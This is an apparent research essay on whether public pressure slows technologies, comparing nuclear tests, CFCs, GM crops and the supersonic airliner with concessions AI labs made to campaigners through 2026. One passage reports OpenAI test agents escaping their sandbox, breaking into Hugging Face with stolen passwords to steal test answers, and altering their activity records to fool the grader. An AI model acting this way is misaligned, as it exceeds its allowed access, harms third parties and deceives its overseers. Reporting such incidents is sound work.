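Consumers and campaigners helped end most CFC sprays in the United States, but the worldwide phase-out depended much more on the science and the Montreal Protocol. Harrison estimated that protest raised the likelihood of national bans in the 1970s by 5 to 25 percentage points, and of the stricter international rules that began in 1990 by only 1 to 10 points. The Protocol has ended 99% of world production of the chemicals it controls, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting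 substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops wanted European supermarkets to stop selling GM food and governments to stop approving the crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 33% to 51% of the public in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France. *Go Mobilize*, Harrison's longer study of the case, connects this rise with protests and hostile newspaper coverage, but also with alarm over mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved GM food.

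Between March 1998 and spring 1999, all the major supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products, according to Harrison. Several rival chains, including Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and Carrefour, agreed to buy GM-free ingredients together. They had little to lose, because GM ingredients made food only slightly cheaper and offered shoppers little else.

Governments followed in June 1999, when France and Greece led a group of countries that called for a halt to new approvals, according to a chronology on the campaign site GMWatch, *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004). The group had enough votes to block approvals. Opponents had allies in several governments, including Green parties. Harrison estimated that protest had made this moratorium 30 to 50 percentage points more likely.

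Outsiders could check the supermarkets' promises because European law required labels on GM food. Greenpeace collected policy statements from 30 leading retailers and, from April 2004, sent people into shops across 25 countries to look for labelled products. The retailers' restraint partly lasted. According to *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets?* in The Conversation, in 2015 the websites of the five largest British chains listed about 60 products with GM ingredients, most of them imported.

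The moratorium ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved a variety of GM sweet corn (Scott, *Euro GM moratorium ends*). Even so, in 2018 European farmers were growing GM crops on only about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

American farmers and seed companies had carried on with GM crops throughout. In *Introduction*, Murphy and Levidow describe how the United States kept approving crops that Europe would not accept, which disrupted trade. In November 1999 Reuters reported that European importers were avoiding American maize and soybeans. European opposition therefore cost American farmers some sales but did not persuade them to give up the technology. Europe also risked only somewhat higher farming costs by refusing GM crops, whereas a country that stopped developing nuclear weapons or AI might fear for its security.

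### The American supersonic airliner

Opponents of the supersonic transport, a planned American airliner that would fly faster than sound, won completely. In March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 to end its funding, and the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring it, according to American Heritage. The airliner's sonic boom, a loud shock wave, had given opponents a cause that anyone could understand. Officials knew about the boom before Kennedy approved the project in 1963, according to *Advice and Dissent*. In *The Great Boomdoggle*, Suisman traces the opposition from one man, Bo Lundberg, to a national coalition.

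But senators argued mostly about whether the airliner made economic sense, according to HistoryNet. The project was also at an early stage, so fewer jobs were at stake than there would have been later. Britain, France and the Soviet Union went ahead with their own supersonic airliners but gained little. *The Other SSTs*, in Invention & Technology, reports that only 14 Concordes entered airline service and that each burned three and a half times as much fuel per passenger-mile as a Boeing 747. The United States lost some jobs and prestige by leaving this race, but its rivals did not gain a valuable lead.

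### Do societies often give up tempting technologies?

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people overestimate how hard it is to resist a valuable technology. Her examples include nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate) and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Few countries have pursued human cloning, even though there was no joint agreement to hold back. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) likewise finds that governments and scientists have often delayed or abandoned technologies that seemed inevitable.

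Grace also questions whether AI is an arms race at all. In one of her examples, building a technology costs 1 unit, and a side that builds it alone can take 10 from its rival. But if either side builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs both of them 10. If neither builds, neither loses anything, but a side that builds alone can expect to lose 1. If its rival builds, a side can expect to lose 6 by building too and 10 by holding back. Each side therefore does best by copying the other, as in an assurance game. With these payoffs, this holds if the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, each side would do best to build regardless of what its rival did.

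Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, reply that restraint works mainly when people have good substitutes. Countries that reject nuclear power can burn coal or gas instead. Human cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage. They argue that nuclear weapons are a better comparison to AI because nothing else can replace them, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They conclude that no one can prevent a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. They run a company that aims to automate work, so they have a financial interest in this conclusion.

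Research by AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, supports part of their reply. Its paper *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. By its estimates, geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. But most of the benefits would go to the public rather than to any single company or government. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. A frontier lab can charge for its models and so keep more of the value.

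Still, public pressure can work without eliminating a technology. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can sometimes delay or regulate a powerful technology. Even nuclear weapons spread slowly, from four countries when the test ban came into force to about twice as many forty years later. Grace's examples are good evidence that societies can delay valuable technologies, but few of those technologies offered individual companies as much profit, or governments as much military advantage, as AI might.

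### What AI shares with these cases

| Case | What opponents wanted | What they got | What else helped | Did the rivals stop? | How others checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | An end to all testing | A ban on tests in the air, under water and in space | The Cuban missile crisis, and permission to test underground | The Soviet Union did; France and China did not | Detection from a distance |
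| Nuclear freeze | A joint halt to testing, production and deployment | Milder rhetoric and fewer MX missiles, then arms treaties | Gorbachev, and perhaps Reagan's own views | Both sides cut their weapons, years later | Inspections of missile bases |
| CFCs | An end to CFC sprays, and later to other uses | An American ban on most sprays, then a worldwide phase-out | New evidence and available substitutes | Only after the treaty | Reports on production and trade |
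| GM crops in Europe | GM-free shops and no new approvals | Most of both for several years | Food scares and little benefit to shoppers | No | Labels and visits to shops |
| Supersonic airliner | Cancellation | Cancellation | Doubtful profits | No | Congress controlled the budget |

AI is most like the nuclear cases in the rivalry between governments and the difficulty of inspection. In 1963 negotiators banned only the tests that each side could detect from a distance. A similar agreement on AI might restrict public releases, which everyone can see, while the labs kept training more capable models for their own use. Like the test ban, it could also reassure the public before the race had slowed.

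Like CFC production, frontier AI depends on a few large companies, so it is easier for governments to identify which firms to regulate. But DuPont could sell other chemicals once it gave up CFCs, and a lab that stopped developing more capable models would have no comparable replacement. The damage from CFCs also became measurable, while the worst dangers of AI are still predictions, so each lab can decide how seriously to take them.

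Large data centres are hard to hide, so governments could count them much as they counted missile bases. But AI Impacts points out that outsiders may not be able to tell whether a data centre is training a new AI model or updating a search engine. The supersonic airliner depended on money from Congress, but AI labs raise most of theirs from investors and customers, so legislators cannot stop the AI race by cutting a single budget.

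European shoppers gave up very little when supermarkets removed GM ingredients. Many people already find AI useful, although a halt to new models would not take away the ones they have. The larger difference is that partial restraint may protect people less from AI than it did from nuclear fallout. Each country that stopped testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere reduced the world's fallout, even while others continued. AI Impacts warns that a single very powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case stopping most of the labs would not be enough.

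## What have AI labs changed under public pressure?

Campaigners have won several concessions from AI companies since 2018, but none of those below required a company to develop its models more slowly. Most involved a single contract, document or product setting. They are still the best evidence of what labs will concede, how long it takes, and whether labs later reverse their concessions.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

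In March 2018 the press revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several employees resigned (The Intercept, 2019), and by April about 4,000 had signed a petition (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). On 1 June executives told staff that Google would not renew the contract. Six days later the company published AI principles that ruled out projects "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*).

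The staff won in about three months, and Google gave up fairly little. It kept working on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019, and it did not rule out other military AI contracts, according to The Intercept (2018). Other technology companies had also wanted the Maven contract, so the Pentagon had other potential suppliers.

Google removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025, after six years and eight months. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that Google's chief executive had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. When Bloomberg Law asked for comment, Google sent a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development, according to *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025).

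In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, a number that later grew to about 1,000. This time management told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons for the change. Layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining position. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said Google had also made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing them.

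### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting the agreement existed would break it, Vox explained (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI's leaders said they hadn't known about this threat. Gizmodo reported that Vox then obtained documents with such terms that Altman and other executives had signed.

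Six days after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, released most of them from the ban on criticism, and promised to remove the ban from its exit paperwork. The release did not cover agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online collection of statements by former staff, includes one from a person who had received only an informal email from OpenAI saying it would release them.

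The concession did not put OpenAI at a disadvantage against its rivals. Keeping the clauses might have done so, by deterring researchers who could work anywhere and had just learned that leaving OpenAI might mean losing their shares. The change also made later pressure easier, because former employees could criticise the company without risking their shares.

### Nonprofit control of OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its nonprofit board later controlled its for-profit business. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end that control, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October. In April 2025 more than 30 civic leaders, former OpenAI employees and Nobel laureates asked Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the plan, according to Entrepreneur's *‘Our Mission Remains the Same’*. They argued, in ProMarket's (2025) summary, that the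 plan threatened OpenAI's founding purpose and would remove the safeguards that held the company to that purpose.

OpenAI dropped that part of the plan on 5 May 2025. It said it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). The letter-writers had no power over the company, but the attorneys general did, because they supervise charities under state law. The letter did not get the officials involved; Jennings had begun her review six months before it, after learning of the plan from the news. It may have strengthened their position.

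The two officials then negotiated terms for nearly six months. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) include these:

- The nonprofit appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
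- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission.

The reversal might have allowed some investors to reclaim $6.6 billion or charge 9% interest, according to McKay's *OpenAI Reverses Course on Corporate Structure, Will Keep Nonprofit Control*. But OpenAI kept the part of the plan that mattered most for the race. It gave investors ordinary shares in place of capped profits, which made it easier to raise the hundreds of billions of dollars that Altman told employees it needed.

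The safety committee's veto is formally the strongest check in any of these cases, because the committee could use it to delay a model. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, doubted that the committee would do so. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

### Late safety reports for Gemini

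On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the safety report it had promised governments it would publish for major new models. Journalists and AI policy researchers complained, and Google replied that the release was experimental. About three weeks after the launch, it published a six-page document that critics found thin, and fuller reports followed. The campaign group PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June, and in August 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its promise.

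When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a safety report with it. That looks like a lasting improvement, but campaigners deserve only part of the credit. By then Google had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California had passed a law requiring large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The concession also took little work, because Google had already run the tests described in the report, and writing them up in time for a launch takes a few people some weeks at most.

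### Teenagers on Character.AI and undressed women on Grok

Character.AI runs an app for talking to invented characters. It isn't a frontier lab, but it faced a demand that would have reduced use of its main product. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. Other families sued, federal regulators opened an inquiry, and two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. On 29 October 2025, a day after the bill was introduced, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company's ban took effect within a month.

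The company's ban on under-18s came a year after the first lawsuit. The company said they made up less than 10% of its users, so the ban cost it some but not most of its business. The bill would have imposed the same restriction on its competitors, which made going first less risky.

xAI moved faster, under heavier pressure. Around the new year of 2026, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to undress photographs of women and, in some cases, children. Grok complied, often in public replies. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which angered critics further because it seemed to turn the abuse into a paid service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. On 14 January the company said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

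The leading rivals already refused most such requests, so the fix did not put xAI behind them. But it made Grok less distinctive, since Musk had promoted it as less restricted than other chatbots. The concession was also incomplete, as Reuters journalists who tested Grok afterwards still got sexualised pictures, even when they told it that the people in them had not consented.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

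In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's Claude models and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused (*Pathways to AGI*, 2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree (Farrant, 2026). The company still ruled out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

The government carried out its threat. Nolan reported that Anthropic lost its contract and that the Pentagon ordered the armed forces and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. This was in addition to Trump's ban across the federal government. Anthropic went to court, and in August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and that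 ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Hours after Anthropic lost its contract, OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal that it said included similar limits (Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026)). Many customers sided with Anthropic. Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States that Saturday and the most downloaded app across all phones by Monday (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Pathways to AGI* takes the surge as a sign that Anthropic's principles and commercial interests are more compatible than critics had assumed.

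The surge in downloads came after Anthropic's refusal, so it cannot explain the refusal. It may have reassured Anthropic's managers that the company could afford to keep refusing. But a few days of downloads are weak evidence that acting on principle is profitable, especially since Anthropic lost customers including the federal government and gained mostly individuals on phones.

### What the QuitGPT boycott cost OpenAI

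The boycott of ChatGPT had begun a month earlier for a different reason. In late January a group of mostly left-leaning young activists launched QuitGPT after learning that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a fund that supports Trump. By mid-February the organisers had 17,000 sign-ups on their website, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. Some people who cancelled had other complaints, including a programmer who was already frustrated with the code ChatGPT wrote.

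The Pentagon deal gave QuitGPT a much larger audience. Its organisers claimed 1.5 million participants by 2 March (Farrant), 2.5 million soon afterwards (FOX 13, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*) and four million by June (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). These totals include people who only signed a petition or shared a post. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers, the organisers claimed 4.5 million participants but estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations, less than 5% of that total. The nonprofit had not verified either number.

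Even if the estimate of 200,000 cancelled subscriptions is right, at $20 a month OpenAI would lose $48 million a year. That is only about a quarter of 1% of its annualised revenue, which its finance chief had put at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. The organisers also claimed to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. That comes to $7,500 for each cancelled subscription, or 31 years of payments, and OpenAI had no public share price to check this against.

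Independent data show a sharp reaction that did little to reduce the number of people using ChatGPT. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates by Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use:

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstalls in the US | Up 295% in a day on 28 February | Not given |
| Downloads in the US | Down 13% on 28 February and 5% the next day | Up 37% on 27 February and 51% the next day |
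| Daily users in the US | Down 13% on 28 February, but only 2% below the previous week | Up 12% on 27 February and 5% the next day |
| Daily users worldwide | Up 3% on 2 March | Up 10% on 2 March |
| Subscription revenue in the app | Not given | Up 28% on 27 February and 25% the next day |

QuitGPT's organisers put the rise in uninstalls at almost 600%, twice Sensor Tower's figure for the first day. A percentage rise is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people uninstalled the app. The comparison with the previous week is more useful than the daily falls, because 28 February was a Saturday and people may use ChatGPT less at weekends anyway.

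Claude's gains look large because it started from a small base. ChatGPT had 60 times as many mobile users, so if Claude had doubled its audience by taking users only from ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its users. The two daily increases in Claude's subscription revenue add up to 60%, but they include only sales through the app. All these figures come from the first few days, before anyone could tell how many people would return to ChatGPT.

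OpenAI nevertheless made a concession within days. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it, Nolan reported. According to SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal*, he also said that agencies such as the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, would need a contract change before using OpenAI's services. OpenAI's own staff also protested, and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman probably worried more about losing staff than losing subscriptions, though staff could cite the public anger to support their objections.

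Other labs did not have to match these terms. Google signed its own Pentagon contract two months later. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google's contract lacked even the guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance that OpenAI's seemed to contain. Google also agreed to adjust its models' safety filters at the government's request. Google attracted much less criticism than OpenAI had.

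### Safety scorecards

Critics can also put pressure on all the labs at once by ranking them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades the main developers twice a year. It hopes that bad grades will create reputational pressure to counter the commercial rewards for neglecting safety. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas:

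- how well they test for dangerous capabilities, including through outsiders;
- the harm that their products already do;
- their written safety frameworks;
- their plans for preventing an existential catastrophe;
- their governance and protection of whistleblowers;
- how openly they share information.

Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for existential safety. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", despite its stand against the Pentagon. Journalists asked Amodei about a strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the armed forces had used Claude, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

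The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave seven AI companies an average score of 1.40 on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and a year later the same seven averaged 1.47. The institute added new indicators between the two editions, so even this small rise may not reflect better safety. Anthropic went from 2.64 to 2.66, OpenAI from 2.10 to 2.28, Google DeepMind from 1.76 to 2.01 and Meta from 1.06 to 1.32, while xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65.

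It is hard to find a change that a lab made because of its grade. Meta and others published fuller safety frameworks, but the institute itself notes that they did so as legal deadlines in America and Europe approached. Poor grades did not stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding.

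The scorecard has had its clearest effect on disclosure. In 2026, five companies answered the institute's detailed questionnaire, which included questions about whistleblowing and the internal use of new models. But five of eight had also answered for the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025). Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply in 2026, and Mistral said the grading did not suit the way it develops open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Answering the questionnaire is one of the 37 indicators, so a company can raise its score slightly just by responding.

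### Do labs yield soonest where it costs them least?

One might expect labs to give way fastest on matters that the public can see and that barely affect their ability to compete, and their quickest concession fits that pattern. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model whose warm manner many users loved, with GPT-5. Users complained at once, and a day later Altman said that paying users could have the old model back, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the users' campaign, found that they also discussed moving to other companies' models. Restoring GPT-4o meant running an older model, but it let OpenAI keep customers who might have left.

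| Demand | Who pressed | Time to a concession | Cost against rivals | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring back GPT-4o | Users | 1 day | Running an old model | Until February 2026 |
| Tighten OpenAI's Pentagon deal | Customers and staff | Days | Little | Google later signed looser terms |
| Let former OpenAI staff speak | Journalists and former staff | 6 days | None | Yes, for most of them |
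| Stop Grok undressing people | Press and governments | About 2 weeks | One selling point | Only partly |
| Publish a Gemini 2.5 Pro safety report | Press and researchers | About 3 weeks | Almost none | Gemini 3 Pro had one at launch |
| Leave Project Maven | Google staff | About 3 months | One contract | Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| Keep OpenAI under its nonprofit | Attorneys general and civic leaders | 7 months | Possible claims by investors | The agreements are still recent |
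| Keep under-18s from open-ended chats on Character.AI | Families, regulators and senators | 1 year | Under 10% of users | In force since November 2025 |

The labs made the minor concessions first, but that may be because those were also the quickest to make. An executive could make them with an email or a software change, while the slower ones involved courts and state officials, who take months whatever is at stake. Eight cases are too few to show whether size or speed explains the order, and they are also cases that people remember because something changed.

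Google's two military contracts offer a better comparison, because the company and the complaint were much the same. In 2018, Google stood to lose one contract by refusing the Pentagon, and it refused. In 2026, it risked the treatment that Anthropic was getting, and OpenAI and xAI had already signed with the Pentagon. This time Google did not give in to its staff. The greater risk of refusing probably mattered, but the staff also had less leverage and fewer of them signed in protest.

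QuitGPT's original demand, an end to political donations, is a counterexample. Such donations are public, and stopping them would not make OpenAI's models any worse, yet the organisers were still making the demand months later. Executives may see donations as a way to keep the government friendly, and Anthropic's troubles suggest that the government's goodwill is valuable. Campaigners may therefore underestimate how much a company would lose by agreeing to a demand.

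OpenAI gave way in the dispute over nonprofit control even though few ChatGPT users could have said who appointed its directors and billions of dollars were potentially at stake. It did so because two officials had legal power over the deal. An issue's visibility to the public matters less when someone can block what the company wants to do.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the hardest case to explain by what the company stood to lose. It faced more pressure than any other lab discussed here, and accepting the terms would have kept its contract without slowing its models. Its leaders' motives may have been partly commercial, since Anthropic recruits staff and customers on its principles and would lose some of that appeal by abandoning them publicly. But they refused knowing what the government had threatened, and they had no way to foresee the surge in downloads that followed.

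## Did campaigning bring the labs round to slowing down together?

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind backed slowing AI development within nine hours of each other. Campaigners had been asking for a slowdown since 2023, and some had already claimed credit for smaller shifts. But the labs' leaders had other reasons to change their minds that summer, including a hacking incident, faster technical progress, a petition from their own staff and the threat of new laws.

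### From a pause to a conditional pause

In March 2023 Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing giant AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the labs did not pause. Six months later Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop them, because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

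In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave another reason for rejecting a pause in 2023. He couldn't see what the labs would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 had little ability yet to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so he thought researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later models.

In September 2025 two campaigners went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter spent 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters, demanding that the company stop what he called a global race towards dangerous AI. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* describes the strike as a failure, since Anthropic did not pause. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, went on strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. His group, Stop the AI Race, asked the lab's head, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop if every other lab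 in the world did too.

In January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis whether he would support a collective pause, and he replied "I think so", according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). Stop The AI Race (2026) announced on the page for its next march that "public pressure works", but acknowledged that Hassabis had named international coordination as a major obstacle. He had expressed willingness to consider a pause, which is much weaker than the public commitment the group wanted.

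Amodei sounded similar that month when he and Hassabis appeared together at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Stop The AI Race at first reported on its page that he was ready to meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause, if coordination were possible. It later revised the page to report only that he said the two of them would "figure something out" if nobody else were in the race. But other labs were in the race, and in an essay that month Amodei called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable".

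### Anthropic's dropped pledge and the marches

Anthropic had also promised to halt development on its own if conditions became dangerous. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, five months after the hunger strike outside its office. Quartz reports that the company blamed a regulatory climate in which national competitiveness had come to matter more than precaution. The protests had not made Anthropic more willing to stop alone, whatever other effects they had.

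The protests grew that spring. PauseAI (2026) said more than 300 people marched past the labs' London offices on 28 February. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* gives an estimate of 300 at the peak, while another organiser counted 500 over the whole day. A few dozen people had attended a PauseAI protest the previous summer.

Stop the AI Race marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco on 21 March. When Trazzi (2026) announced the march in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, he expected about 140 people and mentioned Anthropic's dropped pledge. Afterwards he claimed nearly 200 had come and called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Campbell (2026), reporting for local television in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, described "dozens" outside Anthropic.

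Estimates for the next march, on 11 July, vary even more. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* took its figure from the San Francisco Chronicle, while Financial Express put the crowd at about 400. The writer Robin Sloan, who took part, estimated "the low hundreds" in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026). The group demanded only that every major lab's chief executive publicly commit to pausing if every other major lab credibly did the same. Sloan joined because this was a single demand that the labs could conceivably meet. Trazzi quoted an estimate that half the participants came from AI safety circles and half from groups with other complaints, such as opposition to data centres.

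### What Anthropic said in June

On 4 June, between the two San Francisco marches, Anthropic came close to accepting the marchers' demand. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" under certain conditions:

- Other developers at or near the frontier would have to do the same, and they would have to include well-resourced labs in several countries.
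- Each lab would need a way to verify that the others had really slowed, and that nobody was using the pause to get ahead in secret.
- The agreement would have to specify what started the pause, what ended it and who decided.

Anthropic said the systems needed to verify a joint slowdown did not exist yet, and offered to help build them. It argued that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less, mainly changing which company was in front.

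Sloan thought Anthropic had kept the spirit of the marchers' demand despite adding extra clauses, but Trazzi objected that a company that "expects" to pause has not committed to doing so. He was right about the wording, because Anthropic would not be breaking a promise if every condition were met and it kept going.

Anthropic gave technical reasons for its new position and did not mention protesters. By May its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it added to its software. The length of task that AI systems could reliably complete had been doubling about every four months, where previously it had doubled every seven. The company feared that AI systems might eventually design their own successors faster than people could check them.

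### The attack on Hugging Face and the staff petition

The hacking incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July began during a test of its agents' ability to exploit software flaws. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models found an unknown flaw that let them reach the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test's answers, using stolen passwords and further exploits. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that the agents had communicated through a shared software repository and later altered records of their activity to fool the automated grader.

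Hugging Face detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident might have met the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to stop until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this.

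A week later, on 28 July, staff at competing labs published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. Stan (2026) stressed in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and the number of signatures soon passed 1,200, three times the largest estimate of turnout at the July march.

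OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the employees' petition, but neither promised to slow down. Axios reported that OpenAI had helped with the wording. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced both endorsements. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI progress might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and Anthropic pointed to its own research on recursive self-improvement.

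The signers wanted different things from pacing, as The Decoder also noticed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the labs had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Nate Soares, who runs an organisation that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, complained that the text understated the danger. All the signers could accept the text because it made a mild request, for tools that might be useful later.

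### From Coxon's resignation to Amodei's essay

By early September the labs were already talking publicly about slowing down. In August, OpenAI had said it was slowing the expansion of some of its most advanced training runs. A 4 September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) called on all the labs to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one understands the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026).

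Coxon resigned from Anthropic the next day, 8 September, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI behave as intended, said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

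Coxon's warning was harder to dismiss as a sales pitch than an executive's would have been. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He was warning about what labs would do as the pressure increased.

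Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei wrote that the labs must slow the pace at which they improve their models. His plan had three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab would admit them on a continuing basis to check that it kept its safety commitments and to report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei said that some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
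- **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause.

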